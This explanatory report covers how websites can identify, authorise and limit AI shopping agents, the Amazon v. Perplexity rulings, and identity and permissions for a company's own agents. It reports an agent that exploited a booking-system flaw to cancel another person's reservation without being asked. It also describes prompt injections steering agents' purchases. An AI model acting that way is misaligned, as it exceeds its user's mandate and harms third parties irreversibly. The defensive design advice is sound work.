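As an alternative, South and colleagues suggest verifiable credentials, signed statements that the user keeps and shows when necessary. A customer could prove they are over 18 without revealing their name, and the issuer doesn't have to take part in each check. However, the tools for renewing and revoking these credentials are less developed than those for ordinary logins.

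Fortune describes another Cloudflare service that gives a user a permanent web address as an identity for their agents. The user can remain pseudonymous, but if they use the same address everywhere, shops can still link their visits.

PACT, short for Private Access Control Tokens, would reveal less. A site that already knows a customer, perhaps from years of orders, would give them an anonymous token. The customer's agent could then show it to an unfamiliar site as evidence that another site vouches for the user, without revealing who the user is. *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June that Cloudflare, Mozilla, Google and Microsoft were developing the protocol. PACT would help a site decide whether to admit an agent, but the site would still need a separate mandate or token to know what the user allowed.

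Anonymous systems could also require users to prove more over time. PC Gamer's *'Increasingly the distinction between bots and humans is moot'* reports the concern that, once the technology is in place, "what gets proven can expand". For instance, sites might first ask for proof of good behaviour and later require an account with a particular company. People without that account would lose access, even though nobody was tracking them.

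For most shops, an identifier that works only on their own site seems enough. It lets them limit or block an abusive account, and they learn the customer's name and address anyway when they deliver something. A scalper blocked by one shop can still move to the next or open a new account, but human scalpers can do this too, and shops have not generally needed to identify every visitor across the web to deal with them. Cloudflare is right that agents can do it faster, which is a good reason for stricter limits on new accounts.

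### A valid mandate for the wrong shoes

Suppose the customer asks for Runner 9 shoes in their usual size. The agent takes the size from their last order, which was a gift for someone else, and prepares a mandate for one pair in size 6 at $115. The customer taps "yes" without noticing the size. The order passes every check even though the shoes are the wrong size, because the agent's signature is valid, the token names the right customer and agent, and the basket matches the mandate.

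A mandate can prove that the customer signed certain terms, but it can't show whether the agent understood what the customer wanted or why it chose those terms. For example, a prompt injection in a product review might lead an agent to buy a $119 pair, within its $120 limit, when an equally good pair costs $85.

A valid mandate may also make such mistakes harder to dispute. South and colleagues describe the legal doctrine of apparent authority, under which people can be responsible for what a reasonable outsider would believe they had allowed their agent to do. Courts developed the doctrine for human agents, and its application to AI agents remains uncertain. A signed mandate would give the shop much stronger evidence of the user's permission than appearances alone.

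Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 US states have adopted, a person who makes an error while dealing with an automated system may be able to undo the transaction if the system gave them no reasonable way to correct it. A shop that shows the size prominently before the customer signs and allows free cancellation for an hour afterwards would help this customer more than another signature.

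## Setting a website's rules for agents that visit

An online shop can decide which agents to admit and still have no rule for what they may do. It might let an agent read about shoes but not close a customer's account. The shop can start by listing the actions visitors can take, then decide what evidence to require for each and what to do when that evidence is missing.

### Sorting actions by consequence

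The shoe shop might begin with five actions:

| Action | What could go wrong | Can the shop undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Read a product page | A scraper copies the prices or slows the site down | No, but one page matters little |
| Log in and see past orders | A thief learns the customer's address and shopping habits | No |
| Buy a pair of shoes | The customer gets the wrong pair, or a thief uses their saved card | Yes, easily until the parcel leaves |
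| Change the delivery address | The customer's next order goes to a thief | Yes, if the customer notices in time |
| Close the account | The customer loses their order history and store credit | Only if the shop keeps the data for a while |

The price of an action is a poor guide to how serious it is. Changing a delivery address is free, but a thief who changes a customer's address can then order $500 of shoes to their own door with the customer's saved card. A shop should treat an order to an address added that day as riskier than the same order to the customer's usual address.

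### Deciding what evidence to ask for

Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, asks why anyone wants to identify agents and what identification means for the people they act for. A shop can answer by considering whether evidence about an agent would change what it lets the agent do. It would show a product page to almost anyone who isn't overloading the site, so it doesn't need to know whose agent is reading. Before it shows past orders, it needs to know that the customer has allowed this. For a purchase, it also needs to know the customer's limits, such as the item, price and date.

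A website is justified in asking the customer for a new confirmation before an agent changes an address or closes an account, even if the agent has a valid token. The customer may have granted the token weeks ago, and the agent may have read a prompt injection since then.

Loosemore, of the consultancy Public Digital, would have services run the Know Your Agent checks on every request with serious consequences. These checks cover the sender, the user's permission and the service's own limits. If any check fails, the service would refuse politely and give a reason.

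The first check in the briefing's diagram is "No signature, no entry." This rule works for a channel built for agents, such as an ordering interface for programs. On the shop's ordinary website, it would block human customers because their browsers don't sign requests, so the shop has to rely on its own limits there.

### Choosing a response

The shop can simply allow an action, or allow it within a limit such as 60 pages a minute or one pair per customer.

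A shop's website can also ask the customer to confirm, but the request has to go somewhere the agent can't reach. An agent in the customer's browser can click a button on the checkout page and may be able to open a link in the customer's email. A fingerprint prompt in the shop's phone app is safer.

Charging automated visitors suits sites that make money from content. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) announced tools for doing this. At a tenth of a cent a page, an agent that reads 20 pages would owe 2 cents, while a scraper that copies 100,000 would owe $100. A shop makes money from orders, so it would probably charge only for unusually heavy reading.

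Redirecting sends the agent to a more suitable place. This could be a product feed, which costs less to serve than web pages, or a page where the customer can grant permission. Unlike the misdirection in Forrester's definition, redirecting gives the agent accurate information.

If the shop refuses an honest agent, it should say what is missing so that the agent can return with the right evidence or hand the task back to the customer. An explanation would also help an attacker testing stolen passwords, so the shop should give obvious attacks only a plain error. Cloudflare lets sites configure the response that a blocked crawler receives. Whether the law allows a shop to refuse a customer's agent is a separate question.

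### A policy for the shoe shop

The amounts in this policy are invented, and a real shop would choose its own from its order records.

| Who sends the request | Read product pages | Log in and see past orders | Buy | Change the address or close the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified agent with proof of permission | Allow up to 120 pages a minute, then charge | Allow if the token covers it | Allow within the token's limits | Ask the customer to confirm |
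| Verified agent without proof of permission | Allow up to 120 pages a minute, then charge | Redirect the customer to a page for granting permission | Allow up to $150 a day, then ask the customer to confirm | Ask the customer to confirm |
| Declared but unverified agent | Allow up to 60 pages a minute, then redirect to the product feed | Ask the customer to confirm if the device is new | Allow up to $150 a day, then ask the customer to confirm | Ask the customer to confirm |
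| Undeclared software | Allow up to 60 pages a minute, then show a CAPTCHA, and refuse clear abuse | Ask the customer to confirm if the device is new | Allow up to $150 a day, then ask the customer to confirm | Ask the customer to confirm |

The rule for purchases is the same in the bottom three rows because the shop has no proof of what the customer allowed in any of them. A verified agent can read more pages because the shop knows whom to contact if it causes trouble, but the agent could still be working for a scalper.

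A cautious shop might refuse purchases from declared agents that lack proof. But if it still accepted purchases from undeclared software, operators would have another reason to hide their agents.

The policy also has a loophole. Suppose the customer's token has a limit of $120, and the only pair in the right size costs $128. The shop rejects the order, but the agent could resend it without the token and fall under the second row, where the limit is $150. The shop should remember what the customer has allowed this agent to do and apply those limits even when the agent doesn't present the token. It can't do that if the agent returns in the customer's browser without declaring itself.

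### Limits that work on undeclared agents

Loosemore advises organisations to prepare both for agents that declare themselves and for agents they can't distinguish from people. A shop can't apply a special rule to agents' orders it can't identify, so its limits have to cover everyone, including people doing their own shopping. Kasada's *AI, agents, and the trust gap* warns that someone can override an agent's own instructions, so those instructions can't replace the shop's limits.

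A spending cap should apply to the day's total spending, not to each order. The shop can also count orders by card and delivery address, because a scalper with 20 accounts could otherwise spend up to the cap on each one.

A fresh confirmation should show the item, size, total price and address, and cover only that order. It could also point out anything unusual, such as a size the customer rarely buys. That might have helped the customer who approved the wrong shoes without noticing the size. The shop should ask for confirmation only on orders that matter, since a customer who has to approve every $30 purchase will probably stop reading the confirmations.

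The shop should send the receipt straight to the customer, because the agent may be the only one to see the page after checkout. The receipt should list what the agent bought and explain how to cancel. It can also name the device or agent that placed the order, if the shop knows.

The shop can let customers undo mistakes in different ways, depending on the action. It could hold parcels for an hour, keep closed accounts for 30 days, and wait a day before sending anything to a new address. Undoing an order doesn't always repair the harm. If an agent buys the last pair of a limited shoe and the customer cancels an hour later, the shop may already have turned away someone who wanted them.

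These limits suit shops better than some other services. Loosemore thinks early payment schemes show that the approach can work, but doesn't yet know whether it will work for benefits, health or housing. A refund can fix a mistaken shoe order, but it wouldn't help someone whose agent gave the wrong answer on a benefits form and left them without money for rent.

### Cloudflare's controls of November 2026

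Cloudflare's *See the agents, set the terms* (2026), published on 4 November, introduced controls for personal agents, which act on a person's behalf. A site can set one rule for agents in general and separate rules for the most popular ones. AiSeek's *Cloudflare adds personal-agent analytics across security and account-abuse tools* (2026), a summary of the announcement, lists three choices: allow an agent, block it, or block it only on pages with adverts. Sites can also see how many requests each agent sends and which pages it asks for.

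Sites that use Cloudflare's account protection can see when a recognised AI assistant logs in or signs up, and for which account, according to Cloudflare's *Changelog*. A fraud analyst could notice a login by an assistant that the customer has never used before. If the login is fraudulent, the site can block that account's Hashed User ID without affecting the assistant's other users.

The record covers only logins and sign-ups, so it doesn't show whether the customer or the assistant placed an order ten minutes later. Assistants that Cloudflare doesn't recognise look like ordinary traffic. The three choices control only which pages an agent may open, so the shop would have to enforce its $150 cap in its own checkout. AiSeek reports that Cloudflare next wants to preserve information about the user when an agent visits the site for them.

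Shops that are new to Cloudflare should check their settings. For sites that have joined since 15 September 2026, Cloudflare blocks agents by default on pages that display adverts. This makes sense for a news site that depends on people seeing its adverts, but a shop that displays adverts beside its products could turn away buyers by accident. Signing requests would not help those buyers' agents, because the block includes verified bots, according to Cloudflare's *Block AI Bots*.

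### Continuous trust ratings

The shoe shop's policy treats an agent the same way on its first visit and its hundredth. In August 2026, Cloudflare's *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* argued that sites should keep judging visitors by what they do instead of relying on a single check. In its example, a person browses a store and then hands the checkout to an automated assistant, so a check on arrival would find only the person. Jones, Samborski and Liao, in *Everything we launched during Agents Week*, summarise the idea as "continuous trust rather than one-time risk".

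Cloudflare's tool for this, Precursor, is a script that runs in a site's pages and tracks behaviour throughout a session. It can change the visitor's bot score mid-session and rechecks whether a challenge the visitor already passed should still count. But the score could worsen when the person in the example hands over the checkout, even though nothing is wrong. To judge trust, the shop also needs to look at the account and the order.

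A shop could make a simple rating from its own records. It might limit each new pairing of a customer and an agent to $150 a day, raise the limit to $300 after ten orders without a dispute, and require confirmation of every order after a disputed one. Rating each pairing is fairer than rating the whole agent service, because one scalper could lower a service-wide limit for thousands of other customers.

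Fraudsters can still use accounts with good ratings. A thief who takes over an account inherits its rating, and a fraudster can place ten small, legitimate orders to earn the higher limit. The shop should therefore keep asking for confirmation of address changes, even when the rating is good.

Shops could also share ratings of agents. SecurityBrief UK's *Experian launches Agent Trust for AI-led commerce* (2026) describes a scheme from the credit-checking company Experian that links agents to verified consumers. The scheme includes a registry that tracks agents' behaviour and other signs of risk. The registry could help a shop judge an agent it has never seen, but it could also spread one shop's mistake to many others. Customers would need a way to see and correct the record.

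### Judging intent instead of identity

Reyzelman (2026) writes in *Intent, Not Identity* that the web's new identity systems will show a site who is visiting but not whether to let them in. ZITADEL, which sells identity software, similarly argues in *AI agents don't need to break in* that a credential shows what its holder is allowed to do but not what they intend to do. Both are right that identity isn't enough, but judging intent also has problems.

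Software infers a visitor's intent from which pages it opens, how quickly it opens them, and whether its basket fits the account's history. A visitor that opens the page for one shoe, checks the delivery date and adds a pair to the basket is probably shopping, while one that checks the stock of every size of every shoe once an hour is probably collecting data.

These guesses fail when people with different aims behave alike, as when a coach who orders 15 pairs for a team looks like a reseller. They also fail when someone disguises their behaviour, such as a reseller who places 15 orders through 15 accounts to look like 15 customers.

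If the shop refuses the coach, the team goes without shoes and the shop loses a sale, but nobody records a mistake unless the coach complains. If the shop serves the reseller, other customers miss out or pay more. If the buyer used a stolen card, the shop also loses money, and the loss appears in its accounts. A shop that adjusts its system only in response to recorded losses will therefore tend to become too strict. Websites may bear the harm from nearly all the agent problems on Cloudflare's list, as Rijo reports, but wrongly refusing an agent also harms the customer who sent it.

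Even judging the user's intent correctly may not prevent harm. Holistic AI (2026) describes an Australian man who asked an agent to book a gym class. He was fourth on the waiting list, so he asked whether it could move him up. The agent found that the booking system didn't check who was allowed to cancel a reservation. It tested the flaw on the person at the top of the list, cancelled their reservation and moved its user up. Nobody had told it to remove anyone, and the cancellation couldn't be undone.

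The man only wanted to get into a class, so a check of his intent would have found nothing wrong. A rule that members can cancel only their own reservations would have stopped the agent, whoever sent it. The shoe shop should likewise test what its systems will accept, including requests its website has no button for.

Guesses about intent seem most useful for responses that barely inconvenience an innocent customer, such as slowing a visitor down or asking for confirmation. Before refusing an order, the shop should have a reason it can state and the customer can dispute, such as a limit of one pair per person.

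### Why businesses and departments disagree

Manic (2026), in *Businesses Treat Your AI Agent 3 Different Ways*, describes the problem as an agent doing things on a customer's behalf that the customer would not do. Three businesses each responded differently in October 2026. Kasada argues that no single policy suits everyone. For example, a media platform such as Reddit may want to block scrapers but still receive visitors from search engines. Businesses may also differ on whether to open their product search to everyone.

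Some large companies have little to lose from strict rules so far. *An AI Agent Is Not Your Next Customer* (Brodzinski, 2026) collects press reports that agents ordered four Uber rides in a quarter. DoorDash received several hundred orders from agents in a quarter, though it makes about 10 million deliveries a day. Airbnb's Brian Chesky also reported very low numbers. These figures may leave out agents working in customers' own browsers, because the companies can't easily recognise them. Agent purchases could also rise quickly. *Your next customer may be an AI agent. Is your business ready?* (Wilson, 2026) notes that in November OpenAI introduced a wallet that lets ChatGPT's agents complete purchases.

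Departments within one shop also disagree, because each is responsible for different problems. Security staff handle break-ins and overloaded servers, so they have reason to refuse software they can't identify. Fraud staff handle stolen cards and disputed payments. They may accept an unknown agent if the customer confirms the order, but sales staff will see some customers give up at that step.

Marketing staff have reasons both to welcome agents and to avoid them. As Wilson points out, retailers design their sites to encourage browsing and write product descriptions to persuade people. An agent told to buy one pair of Runner 9 shoes will probably ignore the socks on offer beside them. But marketing staff also want the shop to appear in AI answers.

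Cloudflare's Business Insights dashboard is meant to help such groups work from the same figures. It compares how often each company's bots read a site with how many visitors the company sends back. This comparison can undervalue shopping agents, because an agent may read 20 pages and buy a $115 pair without sending any visitors.

### Measuring whether the policy works

Four measures would show most of what the departments disagree about. In this invented example, recognised agents try to place 1,000 orders in a month, of which 961 are legitimate and 39 are abusive. The shop compares its current rule with a stricter one:

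| Measure | Current rule | Stricter rule |
|---|---:|---:|
| Legitimate orders refused | 50 of 961 (5.2%) | 165 of 961 (17.2%) |
| Abusive orders admitted | 9 of 39 (23.1%) | 4 of 39 (10.3%) |
| Admitted orders that customers dispute | 14 of 920 (1.5%) | 10 of 800 (1.3%) |
| Admitted orders tied to a customer's account | 690 of 920 (75%) | 640 of 800 (80%) |

The stricter rule stops only five more abusive orders and refuses another 115 legitimate ones. If the shop loses $150 on each abusive order and makes $40 on each legitimate one, the change saves $750 and costs $4,600. A shop that didn't count refused customers would probably still adopt the stricter rule, because it does better on the last three measures.

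The number of legitimate orders refused is also the hardest to find. Staff can review a random sample of refusals, or count the customers who buy the same item themselves within a day of the refusal. The shop can also send its own agents through the checkout every week. squirrelscan's *Blocking AI agents at the edge* warns that a site may allow an agent in robots.txt while its firewall blocks it. squirrelscan's tool checks for this by visiting a homepage as an ordinary browser and under the names of two AI bots. A real agent is a better test, because a firewall may rightly reject a program that only copies an agent's name.

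Abuse can take weeks to appear, since customers may not notice a fraudulent charge until they read their card statement, so the shop should wait before deciding a new rule has worked. It should also separate disputes by reason. "I never ordered this" suggests fraud, while "my agent ordered the wrong size" suggests the confirmation was unclear. Comparing both with disputes over orders that people place themselves would show whether either problem is more common when agents place the order.

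The share of actions tied to an account should be high for purchases, because the shop needs to know whom to contact when something goes wrong. It doesn't need to be high for reading product pages, where a high share may only mean that the shop makes people log in to browse. All four measures miss agents that the shop doesn't recognise, so the shop should also watch disputes across all its orders.

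A shop can test a rule before it affects anyone. Precursor has a monitoring mode that leaves visitors' bot scores unchanged, and the shop can test its own spending cap in a similar way. For a month, it could record which orders would have needed confirmation at $150, then count how many of those orders customers disputed.

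## Whether a website may refuse an agent its user has authorised

A customer can give an agent permission to use their shop account, and the shop can still refuse that agent. Both have some claim to decide, because the account contains the customer's orders and saved cards but sits on the shop's computers and is subject to the shop's terms.

US courts have not settled whether the website's decision or the user's counts. The main ruling so far in the leading case, Amazon v. Perplexity, was decided on the narrower question of whether the agent's maker had accessed Amazon's computers at all. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), no federal appeals court had previously applied computer-misuse law to AI agents.

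### What the Comet browser did

In 2025, Perplexity, an AI company, released Comet, a browser that runs on the user's computer and includes an optional agent called the Assistant. Judge Milan Smith's appeals court opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026) describes how the Assistant shops. The browser loads an Amazon page in the usual way. The Assistant then sends a screenshot of the page to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site.

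Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before the release that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use the store, and repeated this afterwards. Amazon also wanted Perplexity to identify the Assistant in the User-Agent header, which would have let Amazon block it, but Perplexity chose not to. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly changed the header after Amazon first blocked the Assistant.

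Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. The complaint compared Perplexity to an intruder who uses "code rather than a lockpick", according to excerpts in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Amazon sues Perplexity for alleged violations of Computer Fraud & Abuse Act* (2025). Perplexity replied publicly that Amazon "does not believe in your right to hire labor", CX Dive reported.

### Two preliminary rulings on computer misuse

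The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is mainly a criminal law against hacking, but companies can also sue under it. Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or exceeded its authorisation, and obtained information by doing so. It also had to show losses of at least $5,000 within a year. Amazon made a similar claim under California law.

In March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that a court can make before trial if one side seems likely to win. She found strong evidence that Comet entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. On this view, a customer's consent is not enough if the site refuses. PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban* reports that Chesney relied on a 2016 ruling against Power Ventures, which had kept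 sending messages through Facebook users' accounts after Facebook told it to stop.

The order would have kept Perplexity's agents out of customers' accounts, but it never took effect. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused it within days, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction because Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had accessed its computers. Smith reasoned that the law punishes a person who gains access, and the Assistant is a tool. Accessing a computer means entering it, and Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. Receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not count as entry, so the customer had accessed Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help. The Power Ventures ruling didn't decide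 this question because the court in that case had assumed access without discussing it.

The court also applied the rule of lenity, under which judges read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. Amazon's interpretation might have made customers criminally liable for helping Perplexity gain access. The California claim failed for the same reason as the federal one.

Because the court decided the case on the question of access, it did not decide whether a customer's consent can override a site's refusal. It also limited its ruling to the evidence before it and left open whether, on other facts, Perplexity might control the Assistant closely enough to count as accessing the site itself. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, concludes that Amazon can't use these laws to keep out agents running on a shopper's own machine. That is the likely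 result, but the court's opinion is less definite.

Courts may treat hosted agents differently. When ChatGPT Agent opens a shop's page, a computer controlled by OpenAI contacts the shop directly. A court could still decide that the customer is the one gaining access, but OpenAI could not argue, as Perplexity did, that its servers never contacted the site.

On 10 September, the Ninth Circuit refused Amazon's request to reconsider, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case returned to the district court. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that on 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint, which relies on contract law and alleges that Perplexity misled the appeals court. Neither of the two rulings was a final judgment on whether Perplexity broke the law.

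The Ninth Circuit's ruling does not bind European courts, which apply differently worded laws. Under the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform any function in order to get access they know is unauthorised. Sending instructions to a browser might fit this wording more easily than that of the American law. EU rules require member states to criminalise serious cases in which someone intentionally gains access without right by getting past a security measure.

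### What a site can do with its terms

Smith noted that the ruling leaves Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service. These are a contract between the site and the customer. US courts generally enforce such terms if the site displays them clearly and the customer agrees, for example by ticking a box. A customer who sends a forbidden agent may therefore be breaking a contract without committing a crime.

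In September, Amazon began using a pop-up to tell users of Meta's Muse that an unauthorised agent's continued access violated the Conditions of Use they had accepted. According to Constantin, Meta had already declined to remove Amazon from Muse.

A contract gives the site less power over the agent's operator, which may never have agreed to the terms. The site could argue that the operator wrongfully encouraged customers to break its terms, and the Ninth Circuit left such claims open. The site can close the customer's account, but it would gain little from suing the customer over a single purchase, such as a pair of shoes.

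EU law also leaves room for contractual limits. In 2015 the EU's highest court considered a price comparison site that had copied flight data from Ryanair, despite terms prohibiting this. The court held that the EU's database law did not stop Ryanair from setting such terms for data that the law doesn't protect, although national contract law might. That case concerned a company collecting data for its own business, so a customer's agent could raise different issues.

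### Whether an agent must declare itself

The Ninth Circuit did not order Perplexity to label the Assistant. A site can require disclosure in its terms, but no general rule in the US, the EU or the UK clearly requires a customer's agent to announce itself to every website it visits.

Existing disclosure laws mainly protect people from being misled. The EU's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. California prohibits using a bot to deceive someone about its artificial identity in order to sell them something. An agent that messages a human seller might fall under the EU rule, but one that only fills in a checkout form probably would not.

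An operator that gives a site false information takes a greater risk than one that says nothing. But an agent that labels itself as an ordinary browser may not be deliberately disguising itself, since some agents need that label for pages to display properly. A separate signal that an agent is active would avoid this problem, though it would make the agent easier to block.

### Control of the site and choice for the user

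Amazon's argument for control starts with security. Its cease-and-desist letter cited reports that Comet had opened a malicious website from a phishing email and asked its user for banking details. Smith found that Amazon had only weak evidence of danger to its own store. Perplexity argued that Amazon's own expert could not fully reproduce the reported risks. The court pointed out that only one of the risks in the expert's declaration involved a shopping site, and that site was not Amazon.

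The general concern is still reasonable, because a site may have to deal with stolen accounts and disputed orders caused by software it did not choose. Amazon also complains that Muse appears to collect customers' login details. Meta says Muse uses these details from secure storage without being able to see them.

Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. This comparison works best for an operator that runs its own shopping service. It is less convincing for a browser on the customer's computer, which is more like a personal assistant than a delivery company.

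Advertising gives Amazon another reason to object, because an agent can skip sponsored products. PYMNTS reports that Amazon earned about $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025. Sites can legitimately protect the income that pays for their services, but a customer who wants the cheapest suitable shoes has no duty to look at adverts first.

Perplexity mainly argues that customers should be able to choose the software that helps them shop. Agents could also make shopping easier for people who can't use a mouse or read a crowded page. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, supported Perplexity and agreed with the court that users, not Perplexity, operate the tool.

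Agent makers also worry that large sites will exclude competitors. Amazon has its own shopping chatbot, Rufus, and has tested a feature that buys from other companies' websites, according to PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute*. If Amazon admits only its own agent or those of its partners, customers will find it harder to compare Amazon with other shops. Competition law might limit a dominant company's power to exclude agents this way, but US courts rarely force a company to deal with a rival, and the court in this case has not ruled on the question.

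The court's caution about the CFAA seems right. If a site's refusal were enough to make an agent's visit a computer crime, any site could use criminal law to enforce its commercial preferences. But sites don't have to accept hidden agents just because customers are free to choose an agent, and hidden agents can lead to extra checks for everybody.

### Who pays for the wrong shoes

Legislators wrote the main rules on automated contracts and card disputes before AI agents could shop. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person reviewed the transaction. A customer who sends an agent to buy shoes should therefore expect to owe the shop for what the agent orders.

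The Act's exception for a person's own errors may not apply if the customer's agent chooses the wrong size, because the customer may not have made the error. Even when it does apply, the customer must tell the shop promptly and must not have benefited from the goods.

An order that exceeds the customer's instructions is harder to judge. Suppose the customer asked for one pair and the agent ordered two. If the shop never saw the limit, it can argue that the agent appeared to have permission. The customer would have a much stronger case against paying for the second pair if the shop had received a token or mandate for only one.

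Under a 2024 United Nations model law, a shop could not rely on an agent's action if the customer could not reasonably have expected it and the shop knew, or should have known, that the customer didn't expect it. The rule might cover an order for 40 pairs from someone who normally buys one, but probably not an order in the wrong size. The model law has legal force only in countries that adopt it.

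Card protections mainly cover fraud and shops that fail to deliver what they promised. US law caps a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised use at $50, but the cap does not apply to use by someone with actual, implied or apparent authority. US debit card rules also generally do not protect a customer against payments by someone they gave access to, until the customer tells the bank to stop that person's payments. If a court treats the agent as a tool, as the Ninth Circuit did under the CFAA, the bank could argue that the customer made the payment. A purchase caused by a prompt injection is less clear, because the customer authorised the agent but not the attacker.

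In the EU and the UK, customers have a simpler remedy for most goods bought online. They can usually cancel within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, so they don't have to prove that the agent made a mistake. They may have to pay for the return, and the right does not cover everything. For example, a customer whose agent books a hotel for the wrong night may have to rely on the hotel's cancellation policy.

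The customer might also have a claim against the agent's operator, particularly if the agent ignored a clear instruction. The operator's terms may limit what it has to pay, although consumer law can override unfair limits. A record of the instruction would help show whether the agent or the customer made the mistake.

### What sites and operators can rely on now

Amazon v. Perplexity gives customers no general right to make a site accept their agent. A US site can block agents it recognises, subject to competition and other laws, and can restrict them through terms that customers clearly accept. A site in the western states should not expect to be able to use the CFAA to keep out a local agent that works like Comet. The site would have a better case if it told the agent's operator about its rules and recorded any harm the agent caused.

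Operators should not treat the August ruling as permission to ignore a site's refusal. Hosted agents still carry more legal risk than local ones, and even the user of a local agent can lose an account. The safest course is to identify the agent truthfully and stop using it on a site that has refused it, unless the site agrees to different terms or a court rules otherwise. Operators should also warn customers before they send an agent to a site whose terms forbid it.

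## Giving an organisation's own agents identities and permissions

A company can restrict its own agents without a court ruling, but many give them far more access than the work requires because broad access is quicker to set up. NIST's identity specialists describe people sharing their passwords with agents and developers giving agents permanent keys to outside services. Security teams have tried for decades to stop both practices in ordinary software. These practices are more dangerous with agents, because agents work faster than people and decide for themselves how to reach a goal.

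### Listing the agents and naming their owners

The company that sells lamps has to find its agents before it can restrict them. It knows about the refund agent because the support department asked for it. It may not know about others, such as a coding agent that a developer installs on a laptop, or an agent that a supplier adds to software the company already rents. Agents on laptops are especially hard to find because they often work under the employee's own account, so the company's records show only the employee.

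Governments have the same problem on a larger scale. In August 2026 Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said the government had no single system for establishing AI agents' identities across its agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

SpruceID's *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), a response to NIST from a company that sells digital identity software, suggests what to record about each agent. For the refund agent, the entry might look like this:

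| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | refund-agent |
| Owner | Head of customer support |
| Acts for | The company |
| Runs on | The company's cloud servers |
| May read | Support cases and the orders they concern |
| May change | Refunds and case notes |
| Next review | 1 March 2027 |

An agent's owner should be one person, who can say whether the agent still needs its access and will step in if it starts refunding the wrong people. If that person leaves, the company should name a new owner before closing the old owner's account.

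### Giving the agent its own identity

The refund agent should have its own account, because using an employee's would cause the same problems as sharing a customer's password. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that many of the companies that answered a separate NIST request about agent security wanted agents to have unique credentials. They also agreed that NIST's existing digital identity guidelines provide a foundation but don't fully cover agents. Some of these companies sell identity products and so have a commercial interest in the recommendation, but the case for separate accounts doesn't depend on their support.

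The agent then needs a way to prove who it is. A password stored beside the program can leak along with the program's files. SPIFFE, short for Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, avoids the stored password by checking the running program itself, which engineers call a workload:

1. The company registers a name, such as `spiffe://lamps.example/refund-agent`, and describes the program that may use it, including the servers where it runs.
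2. When the agent starts, it asks a helper program on the same server for its identity.
3. The helper finds out from the operating system which program is asking and compares it with the description.
4. If they match, the agent receives a private key and a certificate that carries its name.
5. The certificate expires soon afterwards, often within an hour, and the helper supplies a new one for as long as the agent runs.

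SPIRE is free software that performs these steps. It identifies the program, but a SPIFFE name does not show how the agent will behave. If someone changes the agent's instructions or switches it to another AI model, the program may still match its description and keep its name, so the company has to control those changes separately.

The payment system might run in another cloud company's data centre, with its own way of naming programs. Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE), a group of draft standards, is meant to let the two systems recognise each other's programs. NIST's specialists describe it as emerging work that builds on SPIFFE and OAuth.

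Even with a recognised name, the refund agent needs one account in the support system and another in the payment system, and somebody has to close both when the company retires it. The System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM) gives companies a standard message format for creating, changing and disabling accounts, so a central identity system can update both of the agent's accounts at once. Booth and colleagues suggest using SCIM for agents but point out that it doesn't authenticate them or authorise anything. The published standard also defines records for users and groups but not for agents, so a company has to fit the agent into a user record or add its own fields, such as one for the owner.

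### Issuing short-lived credentials

SpruceID recommends giving an agent a lasting identity but short-lived permissions. The refund agent keeps its name for years, which makes its history easy to follow, but receives permission only for its current task. When support case 5521 opens, the company's login service could issue a token that works for ten minutes and identifies the agent, the payment system and the case. If the case takes longer, the agent's software requests another token, and the login service checks that the case is still open.

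A thief can still do some harm in ten minutes, so the token should work only with the agent's key, as the shoe agent's token did. An extension to OAuth called Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) ties the token to the key. The agent's software signs a short proof when it asks for the token, and the login service writes a fingerprint of the matching public key into the token. Each later request needs a fresh proof that covers the type of request, the address and the time.

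DPoP does not help if the attacker controls what the agent does, because the agent's own software will sign the attacker's request. The proof also does not cover the body of the request, so it cannot be used to verify the amount of a refund.

In September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting tokens. They advise US agencies and cloud providers on issuing, verifying and revoking tokens (Jadhav, 2026, *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*).

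### Connecting to tools through the Model Context Protocol

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting AI models to other software. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads of its developer kits a month, four times as many as at the start of the year. MCP is clearly in wide use, although downloads are a poor count of users because one company's systems can download the same kit many times a day.

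Suppose the lamp company puts its payment system behind an MCP server, a program that offers the system's functions to agents. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the refund agent's software would get access like this:

1. It sends a request without a token. The server rejects it and returns an address for details of the login service, usually with a list of the permissions the request needs.
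2. The agent's software finds the login service and identifies itself.
3. It asks for those permissions and names the one server where it will use them.
4. A user signs in and agrees, and the login service issues a token, as in any OAuth exchange.
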